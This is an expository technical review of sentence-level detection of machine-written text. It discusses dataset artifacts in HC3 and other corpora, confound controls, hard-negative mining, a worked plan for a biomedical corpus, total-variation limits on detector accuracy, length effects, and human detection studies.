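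Guo and colleagues also gave a classifier the question along with the answer. When the classifier was trained on raw whole answers, adding the question raised its F1 on English sentences from 0.819 to 0.927 but lowered its F1 on Chinese sentences from 0.836 to 0.806. A much simpler detector counted how many words were among GPT-2's 10, 100 or 1,000 most likely guesses. After training on English sentences, it reached an F1 of 0.882 on English sentences.

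The averages don't show the large differences between subjects. Guo and colleagues found that the classifier trained on filtered whole answers had an F1 on ChatGPT's sentences of 0.93 for the Reddit questions, 0.80 for medicine and only 0.27 for general knowledge.

### Why the scores are so high

Part of the explanation is a flaw in the corpus. Tian and colleagues noticed that the human answers often have a space before the full stop, as in "Same thing for best sellers .", while ChatGPT's don't. The spaces are probably left over from software that separated words from punctuation in an older dataset. RoBERTa's tokenizer turns an ordinary full stop into token 4 and one after a space into token 479. Calling a sentence human whenever it contains token 479 gives an F1 of 0.821 on HC3's sentences, slightly better than the 0.819 of the RoBERTa classifier trained on whole answers.

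The spaces can't explain everything, because the classifier trained on sentences reached 0.984, but they may have helped it too. Tian and colleagues got a much lower 0.586 on sentences after training RoBERTa on whole answers. One would expect this result if they had removed the spaces and the original classifier had relied on them. They recommend removing the spaces but don't state whether they did so for that run.

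*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a test of the detector released with HC3. The detector correctly flagged 183 of 500 machine-written scientific abstracts from M4, a benchmark covering several subjects. Voznyuk and Grabovoy then changed only the formatting of these abstracts to match the human ones, mainly by breaking the lines at typical lengths and doubling some spaces. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts to match other machine-written ones. The human formatting reversed about 106 more of the 183 correct verdicts than the control did, a difference of 58 percentage points. The detector wasn't trained on these abstracts, so it had probably learned from HC3 to treat irregular spacing as a sign of human writing.

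Differences in answer length matter little to detection on HC3. *Detecting the Machine* removed repeated questions from the corpus and matched each human answer with a ChatGPT answer whose word count was within 20%. RoBERTa still had an AUROC of 0.9994, and a small network with fewer than five million parameters did equally well. The preprocessing apparently did not remove the stray spaces.

HC3's quirks probably explain only part of why it is easy to classify. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) compared three detectors on datasets from research papers and public contests. The two zero-shot detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, got their best F1 scores on HC3, at 0.93 and 0.97. They can't learn a corpus's quirks because they don't train on it, but the quirks may still affect their results, since a stray space makes a human sentence less probable under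 a language model.

Gritsai and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of a dataset directly. In one test, they replaced words with synonyms and measured how far each text's vector moved. They argue that in a good dataset, human and machine texts should move about equally. HC3 had the second-largest imbalance of the 18 datasets and subsets they examined. They concluded that every dataset failed at least one of their tests, but the tests have no natural pass mark, so how the datasets rank is more informative than whether they passed.

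Other corpora have similar flaws. Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten sets of scientific texts using 27 surface features that don't depend on the words themselves, such as sentence length, digits and line breaks. A simple classifier using only these features reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 to 0.997 on three sets of abstracts from arXiv, a preprint server. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters, while the machine-written ones were mostly a single block. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2% of the machine-written ones did, so checking for a double space classifies 99% of the abstracts correctly. Splitting these abstracts into sentences would not fix the problem, because a 150-character human-written sentence would usually contain a line break or two.

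A corpus can be easy to classify even when its formatting is clean. Two of the sources that Voznyuk and Grabovoy studied, GPABench2 and CHEAT, consist of abstracts whose formatting barely differs between the classes, yet word frequencies alone separate them with a score of at least 0.99. The main surface difference is average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real difference of style. A high score can therefore mean that the task is easy for the chosen genre and prompt, without any error in the data.

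ChatGPT is used for more than answering questions, so *HC3 Plus* (2023) adds tasks in which the model must keep the meaning of an existing text, such as paraphrasing. These tasks give the model less freedom over content, so its output should be closer to the human original and therefore harder to detect.

### Confounds and how to control them

A confound is any difference between the human and machine collections other than who wrote them. The classifier may use it as a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with authorship.

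| Confound | How it can reveal the class | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The human texts are about investing and the machine texts about health | For each human text, ask the model for one on the same subject |
| Length | The model writes longer answers than people do | State a length in the prompt and drop badly matched pairs |
| Formatting | Only one class has line breaks, curly quotation marks or stray spaces | Run the same cleaning code on both classes |
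| Tokenisation | An invisible difference becomes a different token | Clean the text before tokenising it, and compare tokenizers |
| Date | Only the newer class mentions recent events | Use human text from before 2022 and generate the machine text from its titles |
| One fixed prompt | Every machine text has the same tone and structure | Vary the prompts and sampling settings, and keep some for the test |

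Cleaning has to cover characters that look almost identical. *GPT-Sentinel* (2023) found curly closing quotation marks in ChatGPT's text where the human-written web pages had straight ones. ChatGPT also put exactly two line breaks between paragraphs, while the web pages had between two and six. *GPT-Sentinel* converted the special characters to plain ones and deleted the extra line breaks. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's tests on cleanly formatted sets, such cleaning before training raised the macro-F1 of detectors trained on flawed sets from 0.33 to 0.65.

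The tokenizer also affects how much formatting matters, because some tokenizers, including DeBERTa-v3's, discard extra spaces and line breaks. DeBERTa-v3 scored 0.795 on the M4 abstracts, where the simple classifier with 27 surface features scored 0.995. If DeBERTa-v3 and RoBERTa score differently on such data, the difference may come from their tokenizers.

Controlling text length can leave unfinished sentences in the corpus. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) asks the model for about 150 words, or 30 for short medical answers, and then cuts each human and machine text to the length of the shorter one. This works for whole texts, but the cut usually falls in the middle of a sentence. *Detecting the Machine* stopped its Mistral model after 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which can leave an unfinished sentence in the machine class only. The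 simplest solution is to discard the last sentence of any truncated text.

A corpus generated with a single prompt teaches the classifier only one version of the model's style. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that all of HC3's ChatGPT answers are in the model's default style and that a prompt such as "Pretending you are Shakespeare..." could defeat their detectors. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, built a more varied corpus. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four genres and had seven language models write a counterpart to each text with six kinds of prompt, which gave 504,000 machine texts. One kind of prompt supplied only basic details such as the title and length, another included three human examples, and another had the model criticise and revise its own draft. They trained a separate detector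 on each combination of genre, model and prompt. The detectors were nearly perfect on the combination they were trained on and substantially worse on others.

Training on text from a wider range of generators also helps. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) trained detectors on 12,000 texts from two, three, four or five families of language models and tested them on a family they had not seen. The paper's own method beat a standard BERT classifier by 0.3 percentage points with two families and by 5.1 with five. Every run used the same number of texts, so the experiment can't show whether more data would also have helped, although the paper concludes that diversity matters rather than volume.

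Using human text from before 2022 avoids mistakenly labeling machine-written sentences as human. Voznyuk and Grabovoy cite an analysis of 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, that estimated 13.5% of those from 2024 were written with help from a language model. If the machine text were about current subjects, a classifier could learn to separate it from the older human text by date instead of by who wrote it. Generating the machine text from the titles of the human texts mostly prevents this.

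If the corpus pairs human and machine answers, all answers to the same question should go in the same split, for the same reason that all the sentences of a document should stay together.

### Mirror texts and hard negatives

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a more elaborate version of pairing. Both work at Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. For each human text, they have a model write a "mirror" that matches its subject and length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the star rating, the restaurant's name and the word count. For an essay, they ask the model to suggest a title for the original and then write an essay of the same length with that title. Some prompts include the opening of the human text so that the model continues in a similar style. They also remove remarks such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the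 model's output.

With mirrors alone, accuracy stopped improving at about 40,000 examples per kind of text and did not exceed 98% even with 100,000. Emi and Spero attribute this to most examples being too easy. Larger errors change the weights more, so a human text that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.9 has 900 times as much effect as one that it correctly scores at 0.001. A human text that the classifier takes for machine-written is called a hard negative.

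They trained a first classifier on 360,000 examples and ran it on about 24 million human texts to find those it wrongly flagged as machine-written. They then sampled up to 10,000 of these false positives from each kind of text, generated a machine-written mirror of each, added both to the training data, and trained again. They repeated this until the classifier stopped improving. The mirrors are essential because if the builder adds only a wrongly flagged bland hotel review, the classifier may learn that bland hotel reviews are human-written and miss the machine-written ones. With a mirror of the same review in the other class, it has to find some other difference.

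The false positive rate on human texts that Emi and Spero had kept out of the mining fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. It fell from 1.54% to 0.04% for scientific papers and from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia. These are large improvements, but they were measured on whole documents. The finished detector missed only about 1.4% of the machine texts in a separate benchmark, but there is no such figure for the first classifier, so we can't tell whether mining caused more machine texts to be missed.

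The report is also inconsistent in places. It gives the false positive rate on emails, which the classifier did not train on, as 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another. It describes performance on student writing, which the mining excluded, as unchanged, but lists a drop from 0.75% to 0.04%.

Mining would be less effective on single sentences. Some human sentences are false positives because a chat model would write exactly the same words. The machine-written mirror may then be identical to the original, and adding both would only give the same sentence conflicting labels.

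### A corpus of biomedical abstracts

A medical journal that wants to know which sentences of an abstract came from one particular chat model might save work by using an existing corpus. *AI-Generated Scientific Text Dataset (AIGTxt)* (Alhijawi, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) provides 10,821 paragraphs in ten fields, including medical research, with equal numbers of human, ChatGPT and mixed texts. The human paragraphs come from papers published before 2022.

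AIGTxt isn't a good fit, however, because it has only about 360 human paragraphs per field on average, and they come from introductions and literature reviews, which rarely report results. ChatGPT produced its versions by rephrasing the human paragraphs, so a classifier trained on them would learn to recognise rephrasing rather than abstracts that ChatGPT wrote itself. The journal therefore builds its own corpus.

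The journal's data team takes 12,000 English abstracts published between 2015 and 2021 from PubMed, with at most 20 from any one journal. The date range keeps sentences written by chat models out of the human class, and the limit per journal keeps the classifier from treating one journal's house style as the human style. The team includes trials, laboratory studies and reviews, because a classifier trained only on trial abstracts might flag the more general prose of a review as machine-written.

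**Machine texts.** For each paper, the chat model receives the title, the keywords and a list of the main numerical results, and writes an abstract. If it had only the title, it might avoid specific figures, and the classifier could learn that digits mean a human author. The model doesn't see the original abstract, because a rewritten text resembles joint writing by a person and a model more than independent generation. Voznyuk and Grabovoy left out rewritten texts for the same reason. The team also records the exact version of the model, because companies update models without renaming them.

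**Prompts and settings.** The team writes six prompts, ranging from a bare request to one that includes three example abstracts, and uses two temperatures. Temperature controls how often the model chooses less probable words. The team trains the classifier on text from four of the prompts and uses the other two only in the test. Training on several prompts keeps the classifier from relying on the phrasing that one prompt produces, and the test shows how well it works on text from prompts that were not used in training.

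Each prompt states the word count of the original, and the team drops any pair whose lengths differ by more than 20%. One script then cleans both classes. It removes headings such as "Methods:", deletes the model's opening remarks, straightens quotation marks and reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to one space. The journal must run this script on submissions too, because text copied from a PDF is full of line breaks, which the classifier has never seen.

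The sentence splitter needs a list of medical abbreviations, such as "i.v." and "vs.", so that it doesn't split sentences at their periods. If people use these abbreviations more often than the model does, the fragments from wrong splits would reveal the class. At ten sentences per abstract, the corpus contains about 120,000 sentences of each class. Stock sentences such as "Further studies are needed" will occur in both classes. The team keeps them, because deleting them from only one class would make the classifier confident about a sentence that is not evidence for either class.

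The team assigns 8,000 papers to training, 2,000 to validation and 2,000 to the final test. It keeps each human abstract and its machine counterpart in the same set, so that the classifier cannot recognise a drug or a patient group from the training data.

A corpus can be checked before training with a simple classifier that uses only formatting features, such as line breaks, double spaces and curly quotation marks. This classifier should do no better than chance. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, such a classifier had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.55. A score of 0.9 would mean that the cleaning code has missed something.

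After the first round of training, the team mines for errors by running the classifier on another 50,000 abstracts from before 2022. If it wrongly flags 2% of their 500,000 sentences, it produces 10,000 false positives. The team picks the abstracts with the most errors, has the model write a mirror of each, and retrains the classifier on the sentences from both versions. The model mirrors whole abstracts because many mirrors of single sentences would be nearly identical to the originals.

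The team reports separate scores for the four familiar prompts and the two new ones, along with the false positive rate on the roughly 20,000 human sentences in the test papers. This rate applies to biomedical abstracts, and accuracy usually drops in a new subject. The test contains no abstracts that mix human and machine-written sentences. To detect three machine-written sentences pasted into a researcher's own abstract, the team would need hybrid documents like those Wang and colleagues collected for SeqXGPT.

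## How much evidence one sentence contains

Even a classifier trained on a well-made corpus will mislabel some sentences, because people and chat models sometimes write the same ones. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how different two sources of sentences are, and so how well the best possible detector could tell them apart. As a simple example, the table covers a school subject in which only four sentences occur, and gives each one's share of all human-written sentences and of all machine-written ones.

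| Sentence | Share of human-written sentences | Share of machine-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "I never liked maths." | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "The test was hard." | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Practice is important." | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "Practice plays a crucial role." | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The smaller shares from each row add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. This sum is the overlap between the two sources, and TV is 1 minus the overlap, or 0.4 here. TV would be 0 if each sentence were as common from people as from the model, and 1 if they never wrote the same sentence.

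As Schnell explains in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), the best a detector can do is assign each sentence to the source that writes it more often. It would call the first two sentences human and the last two machine-written, and would be right about 70% of each class. In general, with equal numbers of both classes,

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

No algorithm that sees only the sentence can beat this limit. A perfect detector would need a total variation distance (TV) of 1, meaning that no sentence could come from both sources, but people and language models can both write "Thank you for your question."

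There is a similar limit on AUROC, which Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The bound follows because TV is also the largest possible gap between the share of machine-written sentences a detector flags and the share of human-written ones it flags. At a false positive rate of $x$, the detection rate is at most $x + \mathrm{TV}$, so the bound is the area under that line, with the line capped at 1. For a TV of 0.4 it is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.82. The best detector for the four sentences only reaches 0.75. To reach 0.82, 40% of the model's sentences would have to be ones people never write, 40% of the human sentences would have to be ones the model never writes, and the rest would have to be equally common in both.

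The limits are stricter for a detector that must keep false positives rare. With a TV of 0.4 and a false positive rate of 1%, it can catch at most 41% of machine-written sentences, and in the four-sentence example it catches only 4%. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Nobody can calculate TV for real sentences, because there are too many possible ones. But a classifier can provide a minimum, as Garland points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026). If its average accuracy on the two classes is $a$, TV must be at least $2a - 1$, since otherwise the classifier would beat the best possible detector. *HACo-Det* (2025), a study of texts that people and models wrote together, trained a classifier on DeBERTa, an encoder similar to RoBERTa. On familiar kinds of text, it correctly labelled 97.8%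 of human-written and 95.4% of machine-written sentences, so TV was at least 0.93 there. This minimum applies to everything the classifier read, which may include neighbouring sentences. The zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT scored 63.8% and 44.1% on the same test, which gives a minimum of only 0.08. A detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that a sentence contains little evidence of its source.

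### What more text adds

A detector can combine weak evidence from several sentences by the same author. Suppose it is right about 70% of single sentences, its errors are independent, and it goes by the majority. Over 25 sentences, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{25-k} \approx 0.98$$

With three sentences the figure is 78%, and with eleven it is 92%.

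Voting counts a weak clue as much as a strong one, so it isn't the best way to combine the evidence. Take a text that contains "Practice plays a crucial role." twice and "The test was hard." three times. The vote is three to two for a human author. But the model is four times as likely as a person to write the sentence about practice, and two-thirds as likely to write the one about the test. The model is therefore $4^2 \times (2/3)^3 = 4.7$ times as likely as a person to write the whole text.

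Real sentences by one author are not independent, however, because they share a subject and a style. A classifier that misjudges one of a formal writer's sentences will probably misjudge others. Suppose it gets 80% of sentences right for three-quarters of writers and 40% right for the rest, which still averages 70%. A vote over 25 sentences is then right for nearly all of the first group but only 15% of the second, or 79% overall. More text wouldn't fix this, because with a thousand sentences from each writer, the vote would be right for the first group and wrong for practically all of the second.

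The vote also depends on all the sentences having the same source. In the essay with three pasted sentences out of 20, a classifier that is right 70% of the time would flag about two of the three and five of the 17 that the student wrote. The majority verdict is "human", which is wrong for the three sentences the teacher wants to find. Pooling helps only if we already know which sentences have the same source.

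Estimating how many sentences in a large collection are machine-written is easier than identifying which ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) compared two ways of estimating this share for academic papers. The first labelled every sentence with either Fast-DetectGPT or RADAR, an older trained detector, and counted the labels. Each detector gave nearly the same estimate whatever the true share was, because RADAR labelled almost every sentence machine-written and Fast-DetectGPT labelled very few. The second method estimated the share for the collection as a whole and was far more accurate.

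Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, worked out how much text a detector needs when TV is small. For independent sentences, the number is

$$n = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the TV for one sentence and $\varepsilon$ is the desired AUROC. The symbol $\Omega$ means that $n$ grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets, by a factor that the theorem leaves open, so only comparisons are informative. If TV falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the detector needs 16 times as many sentences. Raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the number. Ghosal and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but the formula gives an inverse square. The encouraging part of the result is that some number of sentences is enough for any TV above zero.

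Chakraborty and colleagues also have a version for dependent sentences. It divides a text into $L$ topics, where topic $j$ has $c_j$ sentences with a dependence of strength $\rho_j$ between 0 and 1. With $A$ for the expression in brackets above and $B = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(c_j - 1)\rho_j$, the requirement becomes

$$n = \Omega\left(A + B + \sqrt{AB}\right)$$

If the unknown factor is 1 and the total variation distance is 0.4, reaching a target of 0.9 takes about 14 independent sentences. It takes about 30 if the text consists of five-sentence topics with a dependence of only 0.1.

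Their experiments support this. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 when it judged one text and 0.97 when it judged two independent texts from the same source. Their estimate of the best possible AUROC from word sequences rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. Part of that rise is probably an artefact of the small sample. Each dataset had only 500 human passages and 500 from GPT-2, so most six-word sequences would occur once, and even two samples of human text would share few of them.

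The amount of text available depends on the use. An investigator who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts, while a teacher who suspects a single sentence has only that sentence to examine.

### Accuracy and length in practice

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how text length affects three zero-shot detectors. They collected human-written encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, had two small open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) write passages on the same topics, and cut all the texts to lengths between 10 and 200 tokens. For each length, they set a threshold intended to flag 5% of human texts and counted how many machine-written texts each detector caught. They also tried the 200-token threshold at every length. The table shows two of the detectors: Binoculars, which compares a text's perplexity under two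 related models, and log-likelihood, the average log-probability of the tokens.

| Tokens | Caught by Binoculars | Caught by log-likelihood | False positives with the 200-token threshold, Binoculars | False positives with the 200-token threshold, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 9.7% | 21.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
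| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

At 25 tokens, the average length of an HC3 sentence, Binoculars catches about one machine-written text in seven, while random flagging would catch one in twenty. Some of the jump in its detection rate between 100 and 200 tokens comes from a change in the mix of texts. Few of the news articles were long enough for the last row, and Binoculars detects machine-written reviews much more easily than machine-written news.

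The false positives in the table arise because these scores are averages over tokens, and an average over few tokens fluctuates more. If a threshold gives a false positive rate of $\alpha$ at $n_0$ tokens, and the average score of human text doesn't change with length, the rate at $n$ tokens is

$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point below which a share $1-\alpha$ of it lies. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts of 200 tokens should flag 12% of those with 50. Binoculars roughly follows the formula. Log-likelihood doesn't, because a language model has little context for the first words of a text and finds them improbable. Short texts therefore look more human to it, and the long-text threshold catches even fewer machine-written ones.

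Janga and Zhan also derive the minimum length for a detector of this kind:

$$n^{*} = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}\, s_h + z_{1-\beta}\, s_m)^2}{\rho\, g^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the average token scores of human and machine text, $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the spreads of the human and machine scores, $1-\beta$ is the desired detection rate, and $\rho$ is a discount for dependence between tokens. With a gap of 0.25, spreads of 1 and a discount of 0.54, catching 80% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% takes 298 tokens. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of tokens required, the same inverse-square relationship as in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem. Janga and Zhan estimate from their measured scores that log-likelihood needs about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% at a false positive rate of 5%. For shorter texts, they propose that a detector report "insufficient evidence at this length"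 instead of a verdict.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) also found that length matters, but that it affects detectors differently. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of longer machine-written texts and 32% of those cut to 50 words. Binoculars was stable across lengths, which conflicts with Janga and Zhan's result. The difference may come from the choice of texts and generators. RADAR caught 74% of the short machine-written texts, up from 24% of the longer ones, but it also flagged 61% of the short human texts.

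A detector trained for the task can do much better on short texts than these zero-shot scores suggest. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested one on Kazakh. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. Adding shortened texts to the training data reduced this to 13.2%. Fitting the threshold to short human texts instead, with no extra training, reduced it to 1.5%, and the detector still caught 79.4% of 50-word machine-written excerpts. With both changes, it flagged 1.3% of the human excerpts and caught 67.3% of the machine-written ones, so the extra training added little once the threshold was fitted.

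*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the human texts a trained classifier wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it recognised as human. The most common length was 34 words for these false positives and 14 words for the machine-written texts it missed, about one sentence in each case. But Guo and colleagues' classifier, trained on sentences, reached an F1 of 0.98 on single HC3 sentences, so a short text can be enough when the test data closely resembles the training data.

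### How well people do

People also need more than one sentence to recognize machine-written text. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), raters first judged a 16-token excerpt, about the length of a short sentence, and then longer ones. The better group of raters exceeded 70% accuracy at the longest length, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used a game in which players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and tried to find the first machine-written sentence. Each passage began with human text, and in most rounds a language model, usually a version of GPT-2, took over at some point. University students made 21,646 guesses and chose the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. In rounds with at least one machine-written sentence, they chose a machine-written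 sentence 72.3% of the time, but this measure is lenient, since a player who always chose the last sentence would score 100%.

Players earned up to five points for a guess, depending on how close it was. They averaged 2.08, compared with 1.31 for random guessing. As a check, Dugan and colleagues included passages that switched to an unrelated news article. These switches should have been easy to spot, but players averaged only 2.75 on them. Some players were much better than others, and those who received detailed instructions and extra credit for points improved with practice. All players could compare each sentence with the ones before it, so an isolated sentence would presumably be harder to judge.

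Experienced readers do far better on whole articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge articles of under 1,000 words. On the first 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, the four people who rarely or never used chat models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The five who often did flagged 93% and 4%. Over 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once. The vote worked well because the readers made different mistakes. For example, one of them caught 100% of the articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and the others outvoted that reader.

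These readers relied mostly on words that chat models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and also on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. A single sentence may contain the word "crucial", but it can't show how an article is organised. The two studies also differ in their readers, generators and tasks, so length alone can't account for the gap between them.

### The argument that detection must fail

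Before chat models, readers did worse as the models grew. Dugan and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which accuracy was at best 71% on text from GPT-2 Large and 62% on text from the larger GPT-2 XL, and no better than chance on GPT-3. If this trend continued, nobody could detect machine-written sentences in the end. Stated in terms of TV, the argument has four premises:

1. No detector that sees only a sentence can be right more often than (1 + TV)/2.
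2. A single TV describes the distance between human and machine writing.
3. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, so TV falls as models improve.
4. TV will keep falling until it is close to zero.

Detectors will therefore eventually do no better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues make this argument cautiously, explicitly assuming that total variation distance (TV) falls. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection a "transient phenomenon" that lasts only until models come close enough to human text.

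The proven limit on accuracy applies to a particular pair of sources, and there is no single human or machine source. Schnell notes that a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth revision don't write from the same distribution, and that a model's output changes with the prompt, version and settings. The same detector can do much better on one pair than on another. At 50 tokens, Binoculars caught 41% of the machine-written reviews in Janga and Zhan's test but 11% of the encyclopedia passages. The Kazakh detector caught 99.8% of full-length texts from familiar generators but only 48% and 69% from two models built for Kazakh, whose output is closer to human Kazakh.

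The variety of human writers can make detection difficult even if models never improve. Garland shows that if a share $\pi$ of students write within a total variation distance of $\delta$ of the model, a detector that catches a share $\beta$ of machine texts must have an average false positive rate of at least $\pi(\beta - \delta)$. If 10% of students write within 0.05 of the model and the detector catches 80% of machine texts, it must flag at least 7.5% of human essays on average. If a university required a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the detector could catch no more than 6% of machine texts.

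These inputs are illustrative, and the evidence for them is indirect. Garland cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, though those detectors may have been poor. Schnell describes a study of graduate admissions test essays in which purpose-built detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native writers.

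A model's first round of training, on ordinary text, roughly does teach it to imitate human writing. It reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit human text. *Uncertainty in Authorship* cites Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \leq \sqrt{D/2}$, which means that the total variation distance (TV) must approach zero as $D$ does. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of a sentence. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 for a 25-token sentence, the average divergence per token must be at most 0.0008, which is a very close fit.

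A model that fitted human text perfectly would still write differently from people if its developers limited its choice of words. *STADEE* (Chen and Liu, 2023) describes the usual method, nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set total probability, such as 95%. If it discarded 5% of the probability at every step, a person would use at least one discarded token in a 25-token sentence with probability $1 - 0.95^{25} = 0.72$, whereas the model never would. The total variation distance (TV) between human and model sentences would then be 0.72. In practice the discarded share is often smaller, and a detector could fully exploit the difference only if it knew the model's probabilities and the prompt.

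Developers of chat models then add further training that rewards clear, polite and complete answers rather than a match with average human prose. This training probably caused the overuse of certain words that Russell and colleagues' readers noticed. *Human Texts Are Outliers* measured an average cosine distance of 0.30 between machine-written texts, 0.47 between human ones and 1.60 between the two groups. The last figure is so large that the vectors probably come from an encoder already trained to separate the groups, so comparing the two within-group distances is more informative.

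The evidence that better models have a smaller TV is old and narrow. Sadasivan and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text it was trained to imitate, and found that TV fell as the model grew. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group, which removes almost all information about wording. Their other test used artificial three-token sequences, and neither test included a chat model.

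Results with chat models are mixed. When Russell and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to o1-pro, the commercial detector GPTZero went from catching 100% of the articles to 77%, while Pangram still caught 100%. The o1-pro articles had lost some of the signs GPTZero relied on but still contained enough evidence for Pangram to detect them. Luo and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3.2's sentences easier to detect than Kimi K2's, although they had matched both closely to human text in perplexity and DeepSeek's looked much like expert human writing. This is probably because DeepSeek's inserted sentences differed more in length from the human ones around them.

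TV is still large for whole texts. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, trained RoBERTa to tell student essays of up to 320 words from essays that GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.3 wrote from the task description alone. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.998, which requires a TV of at least 0.94 by the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues. On longer texts, Desai and colleagues (2026) caught 97% of the machine-written ones with almost no false positives, which implies a TV of at least 0.97. Single sentences can contain much less evidence than these figures suggest, because 25 independent sentences with a TV of 0.4 each would give a text a TV of at least 0.96.

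Chakraborty and colleagues answer the argument by saying that a detector can make up for a small total variation distance with more text, but this doesn't help with a lone sentence. Detecting a lone sentence therefore depends on how closely the generator matches the particular writer. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem also applies when the human source is one person. If a student trains a model on her own essays, its sentences may become very hard to distinguish from hers, even if chat models in general still write in a recognisable style.

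## Class balance and the decision threshold

Whether a detector should flag a sentence depends on its wording and on how common machine-written sentences are. Suppose 30 students each hand in a 20-sentence essay, and ten of them have pasted in three sentences each from a chat model. Then 30 of the 600 sentences, or 5%, are machine-written. This share is the prevalence, and the teacher doesn't know it. The training ratio is the share of machine-written sentences in the classifier's training data, and the test ratio is their share in the data used to measure its errors.

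The ratio of machine-written to human-written sentences in the training data shifts the classifier's scores, and the ratio in the test data affects its published accuracy and F1. The share of the teacher's flags that are right depends on how common machine-written sentences are in this class. A detector with excellent benchmark results can be wrong about nearly half of the sentences it flags there.

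### Balanced documents, unbalanced sentences

Equal numbers of human and machine documents don't guarantee equal numbers of sentences. When Guo and colleagues sampled one human and one ChatGPT answer to each question in HC3, the human answers averaged 143 words and ChatGPT's 198. If both wrote sentences of similar length, about 58% of the sentences in such a sample would be machine-written. The share would be 79% for general knowledge questions and 48% for computer science questions. The full corpus is mostly human-written because it has more than twice as many human answers. ChatGPT wrote 31% of the answers but roughly 39% of the words.

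Hybrid documents can become unbalanced in the same way. For *Towards Automatic Boundary Detection for Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Essay in Education*, Zeng, Sha and colleagues (2023) deleted sentences from essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10 and had ChatGPT fill the gaps. They chose the number of deleted sentences at random, from one to all but one, which removes half of an essay on average. Yet ChatGPT wrote 65% of the sentences in the finished essays, and 67% in essays with a single switch between pupil and model. Sentences from both sources averaged about 22 words, so ChatGPT probably wrote more sentences than it replaced.

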